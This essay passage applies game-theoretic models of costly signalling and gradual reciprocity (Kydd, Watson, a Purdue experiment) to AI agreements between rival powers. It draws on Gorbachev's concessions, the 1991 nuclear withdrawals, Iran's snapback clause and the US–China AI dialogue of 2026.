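Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. In each of his model's two rounds, both sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and neither knows the other's motives. The model's results depend on how much the second round matters relative to the first.

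*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) restates the model with simple payoffs. If both sides refuse to cooperate, each gets 0. A side that cooperates while the other refuses loses 1, whether or not it is trustworthy. A trustworthy side gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while an untrustworthy side gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α, so α = 0.5 means that the first round matters half as much as the second.

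Suppose each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. Suppose also that cooperating in the first round earns trust in the second, and that refusing loses it. Each type then expects these totals over both rounds:

| Size of first round (α) | Trustworthy side: cooperate or refuse | Untrustworthy side: cooperate or refuse | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 or 0.07 | 0.60 or 0.13 | Both want to cooperate, so cooperation proves little |
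| 1 | 0.67 or 0.33 | 0.33 or 0.67 | Only the trustworthy side cooperates |
| 3 | 0.67 or 1.00 | −0.33 or 2.00 | Both refuse |

Let t be the initial chance that the other side is trustworthy. An untrustworthy side that cooperates at first expects α(2t − 1) from the first round and 2t from exploiting its rival in the second. If it cheats at once, it expects 2αt and nothing afterwards. It therefore cheats at once if α is at least 2t. A similar calculation shows that, when t is below one half, the trustworthy side takes the early risk if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t). The first round separates the types when

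2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

At one-in-three trust, α, the weight of the first step relative to the second, can be anything from 0.67 to 2. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step exists however deep the initial mistrust, and the formula supports this because its upper limit is always above its lower one. But the limits get closer as trust falls. At 10% trust, the first step has to matter between 20% and 25% as much as the second, and no government could measure the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely.

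Kydd's model avoids the problem with sunk costs in the game of restraint. To appear trustworthy, an untrustworthy side has to give up an immediate chance to exploit its rival, which a trustworthy side doesn't want anyway. A first step therefore tests a rival only if the rival could gain by abusing it. For example, a government that lets foreign experts examine a valuable model in a guarded room learns something if they leave without trying to steal it, but it would learn very little from a courteous exchange of views.

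### Why the last step is the weakest

Most real bargains take more than two rounds. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson studied longer partnerships in which the stakes can grow over time and either partner may secretly plan to betray the other. He found that two cooperative partners can build a lasting relationship, however pessimistic they are at first, if they start with small enough stakes and raise them gradually.

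How fast the stakes grow also matters. Suppose a faker can gain 10 by cheating now and values a gain one step later at 10% less. If the prize grows by 50% with each step, waiting is worth 13.5, so the faker waits. If it grows by only 5%, waiting is worth 9.45, and the faker is better off cheating now, while the stakes are still low. Slow growth therefore exposes fakers earlier and with less harm to their victims.

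A power that would like the sequence to continue has to weigh what it would lose by cheating. If cheating ends the cooperation, the power keeps its word at step k as long as

gₖ ≤ δvₖ₊₁ + δ²vₖ₊₂ + … + δⁿ⁻ᵏvₙ,

where gₖ is the extra gain from cheating at that step, v is what each later step is worth to it, n is the number of steps, and δ is the discount for waiting one step. Suppose two powers agree to exchange chip counts, then to admit inspectors to civilian sites, then to examine each other's government models, and finally to share control of large training runs. Let these steps be worth 5, 10, 15 and 20, and let δ be 0.9.

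| Step | Gain from cheating | Value of the remaining steps | The same, if cooperation then yields 2 a round indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip counts | 4 | 35.7 | 48.9 |
| 2. Inspectors at civilian sites | 8 | 29.7 | 44.3 |
| 3. Examining government models | 12 | 18 | 34.2 |
| 4. Shared control of training runs | 16 | 0 | 18 |

With only four steps, a self-interested power gains 16 by cheating on the last one and loses nothing, because no step follows it. Its rival can foresee this and will refuse to take the fourth step. The third step then becomes the last, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier step, and the sequence never starts.

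If the agreement keeps producing benefits after the fourth step, as the last column assumes, cheating is no longer worthwhile at any step, but the margin at step 4 is narrow. If each side also expects a 20% chance every round that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons, the future benefits are worth only about 5, and cheating becomes worthwhile again at the last step. Deterring it would then require a deposit worth more than 11.

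### Testing Kydd's model in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. For each game, a computer paired participants at random. Each player was told their own type but only the odds that their partner was trustworthy, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth 0.2 to 2 times as much as the second, which paid up to $1. Between rounds, participants guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

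The participants responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was least important, and nearly 85% when it was most important. Partners also trusted a cooperative move more when it had been riskier to make. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after a first round of middling importance.

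However, players cooperated far less than Kydd's theory predicts. Under the theory, two trustworthy players should always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes that Yoder and Haynes used. Averaged across the three levels of trust, the most effective first round led to second-round cooperation in just over 40% of such pairs. Even when trust was high, the figure never rose above 54%. When trust was low, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate after first rounds of moderate importance.

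Caution cost the players money. When trust was high and the first round was 0.6 times as important as the second, trustworthy players who cooperated earned 91 cents on average, while those who refused earned 65 cents. Yet trustworthy players refused 43% of the time in conditions where they should have cooperated. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

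The players were undergraduates playing for a dollar, and defence officials may behave differently. Yoder and Haynes think officials might reason more carefully and so come closer to the theory, but officials also have colleagues whose job is to imagine the worst. The players could not talk to each other and met a new partner in every game, so the experiment excluded both diplomacy and reputation.

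The result favours Osgood's advice to continue even if the other side does not respond immediately. If trustworthy players refuse 43% of the time and untrustworthy ones refuse 80% of the time (an assumed figure), one refusal lowers a 50% belief that the other side is trustworthy only to about 35%. Abandoning a sequence after one rebuff would therefore be a mistake.

### Gorbachev's concessions

On 6 August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, an opening concession much like those in Osgood's book. He extended the halt several times and in 1986 let scientists from a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing. Its officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and that nobody could verify a ban reliably. The Soviet Union resumed testing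 in February 1987.

According to Walsh's summary of Kydd's research, the 1985 Soviet proposals to stop testing and missile deployment did little to change American beliefs because they involved little sacrifice or risk. A hostile Soviet Union could have made the same pause, since it would have kept all its weapons and could have resumed testing at any time.

Later concessions were harder to fake. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union accepted the American demand to eliminate a whole class of missiles. It destroyed 1,846 of them, while the United States destroyed 846, and it admitted resident inspectors. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in May 1988. That December, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, which would make a surprise attack on the West much harder. Kydd found that American opinion,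 from the liberal left to Ronald Reagan, grew more trusting in response to costly signals like these and to Soviet acceptance of the anti-Communist revolutions of 1989.

This fits the theory well, but other explanations fit much of the same evidence. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet economy could no longer support the rivalry. A state short of money might retreat whatever its long-term aims, and some American officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted time to recover. Economic decline could also have reassured the West directly, because a weaker Soviet Union was less dangerous even if its intentions had not changed.

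Others credit the Americans. One view is that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. Another is that Reagan had already turned towards dialogue in January 1984, fourteen months before Gorbachev took office, so Gorbachev was partly responding to an American gesture. Gorbachev's reforms at home also won some of the trust.

Walsh accepts that costly signals changed American beliefs but doubts that beliefs alone determined the response. By the end of the decade the United States was willing to reshape NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow, yet it offered little economic help, which arguably mattered more to the Soviet Union. The Democratic-controlled Congress wanted to give more, but President George H. W. Bush blocked it. A state may therefore convince its rival and still get a disappointing response, because several people in the rival's government can each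 veto a reply. An honest power that takes a disappointing response as proof of bad faith could needlessly end a promising series of reciprocal steps.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The quickest exchange came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to respond, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures. Boris Yeltsin announced further Russian cuts in January 1992. Together these steps took thousands of weapons out of service.

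Neither side had the right to inspect the other's actions. Outsiders could see some of the withdrawals, and American nuclear artillery shells certainly no longer had a role in Europe, but nobody verified how many warheads Russia destroyed or stored. In 2004 a senior American official said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its promises. Russia maintained that it had almost entirely fulfilled them. Neither country could settle the argument because they had never exchanged figures for these weapons.

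Bush's offer was also less of a sacrifice than it looked. Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so short-range weapons in western Europe had lost most of their purpose. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, the Americans badly wanted Soviet warheads guarded more securely, and many Soviet officials wanted the same. The exchange made both countries safer, but it was weak evidence of either side's good faith, since even a hostile government would have had reason to make it. Both could tolerate the lack of verification because each still had thousands of long-range weapons.

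### What a threat of lock-in changes

The step condition assumes that the injured side can punish cheating by ending the cooperation, but a faker that has achieved permanent dominance need not fear that. Suppose cheating at step 4 is worth 60 to the faker instead of 16. Future cooperation would then have to yield about 6.7 a round, rather than 2, to deter it. Even that may not be enough, since a dominant state could take what its rival used to give. The power shift problem makes this worse, because the gain from cheating may grow faster than anything the rival can offer.

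Each step therefore has to be small enough that the expected loss from its abuse is less than its benefit. Suppose a power is 85% confident that its rival is honest, values a step at 2, and would lose 200 if it were permanently dominated. If a dishonest rival's abuse of the step had a 10% chance of leading to domination, the expected loss would be 0.15 × 0.10 × 200, or 3, and the power should decline. If a redesign lowered that chance to 5%, the expected loss would be 1.5, and the power could accept.

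Kydd's model, by contrast, calls for a large first step. At one-in-three trust, the first step exposes an untrustworthy side only if it matters at least two-thirds as much as the last. If the last step offers a chance of permanent domination, a first step big enough to tempt an untrustworthy side to cheat would be far too dangerous to take. Smaller, harmless steps would not expose that side, because it would go along with any number of them while it waited for the last. The two powers can instead plan a sequence that never offers such a chance, by leaving out any step that would let either side win outright by cheating once.

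It also helps if the injured side can reverse a step quickly and without the cheat's consent. Some of the measures considered so far are easier to reverse than others. A state that holds a signing key can refuse to renew its rival's permission to run chips. A country can expel inspectors, but they will still know what they saw, and nobody can recall published model weights. Two cautious rivals would therefore do better to begin with permissions and deposits than with disclosures of their best methods or models, even if the disclosures looked more generous.

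### Iran and the snapback clause

The nuclear agreement that Iran reached with six powers in 2015 provided for a reversal of this kind. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Western powers feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them.

The negotiators solved this by changing what the Council would vote on, in a mechanism that became known as snapback. Any participant could report a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *keeping* the sanctions lifted; otherwise, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return.

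France, Germany and Britain invoked the snapback clause against Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the UN Security Council's fifteen votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid and declined to recognise it, so the pressure on Iran was restored less fully than the sanctions' legal force.

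The snapback of UN sanctions could not reverse Iran's nuclear progress. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's estimate. Snapback let the Western powers withdraw the sanctions relief they had given, but Iran kept the knowledge it had gained in the meantime. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, and a few months of unrestricted training might matter more than several years of enrichment.

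The clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which gave the Europeans a reason to use it while they still could. An AI agreement could avoid that pressure with a right of reversal that lasts as long as the agreement. In 2020 the United States tried to invoke the clause although it had already left the agreement. Most of the Council refused to accept this, but the attempt shows why an AI agreement should specify exactly who may reverse a step and on what evidence. Iran had some protection of its own, because the agreement allowed it to stop complying if the sanctions came back. A rival of equal strength would be unlikely to accept a clause that only the other side could use.

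### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China took some early steps of this kind in autumn 2026. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both measures and scheduled the next talks for November.

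Trump immediately set a limit on the exchange. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he believed the United States was at least a year ahead and told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up." After that remark, China had little reason to expect much in return for any disclosure of its own.

On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what the Americans hoped for. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to share ways of keeping human judgment in command. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned that the two countries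 should have no illusions about their differences.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for relations in general, but *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, found no major breakthrough. Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told NBC that both men favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

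Two larger claims followed on 20 November. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Reports of the summit up to 21 November describe neither a separate session of the AI dialogue nor a working incident channel.

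A faker could still do almost all of this without giving anything up. It could attend a dialogue and share methods for testing models while hiding its most important model. It could also easily keep the promise about human involvement. The self-appointing council in the earlier example stays in power through an automated army that takes every order from human beings.

The incident channel could become a real test, because a government that reports an accident reveals something about its systems and risks embarrassment. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking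 into computer systems in either country. Iraq lost credibility by admitting only what inspectors had already found, and a power that reported only what was already in the newspapers would be trusted as little. A prompt report of an incident that nobody else had noticed would be much better evidence.

Meanwhile both governments continued to compete. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries' data centres. China objected and threatened countermeasures. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Osgood's scheme leaves room for firmness, but these policies work against reassuring a rival by placing chips in a neutral country. A state can hardly do that if its own government forbids building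 data centres there or its rival cuts off remote access.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the next step has to be very small. The two governments could use the channel to exchange technical accounts of one past incident each, perhaps starting with one the press had already covered, and then agree to report the next serious one within a few days. Neither would have to reveal a model's weights or slow its research, and either could stop if the other did not reciprocate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
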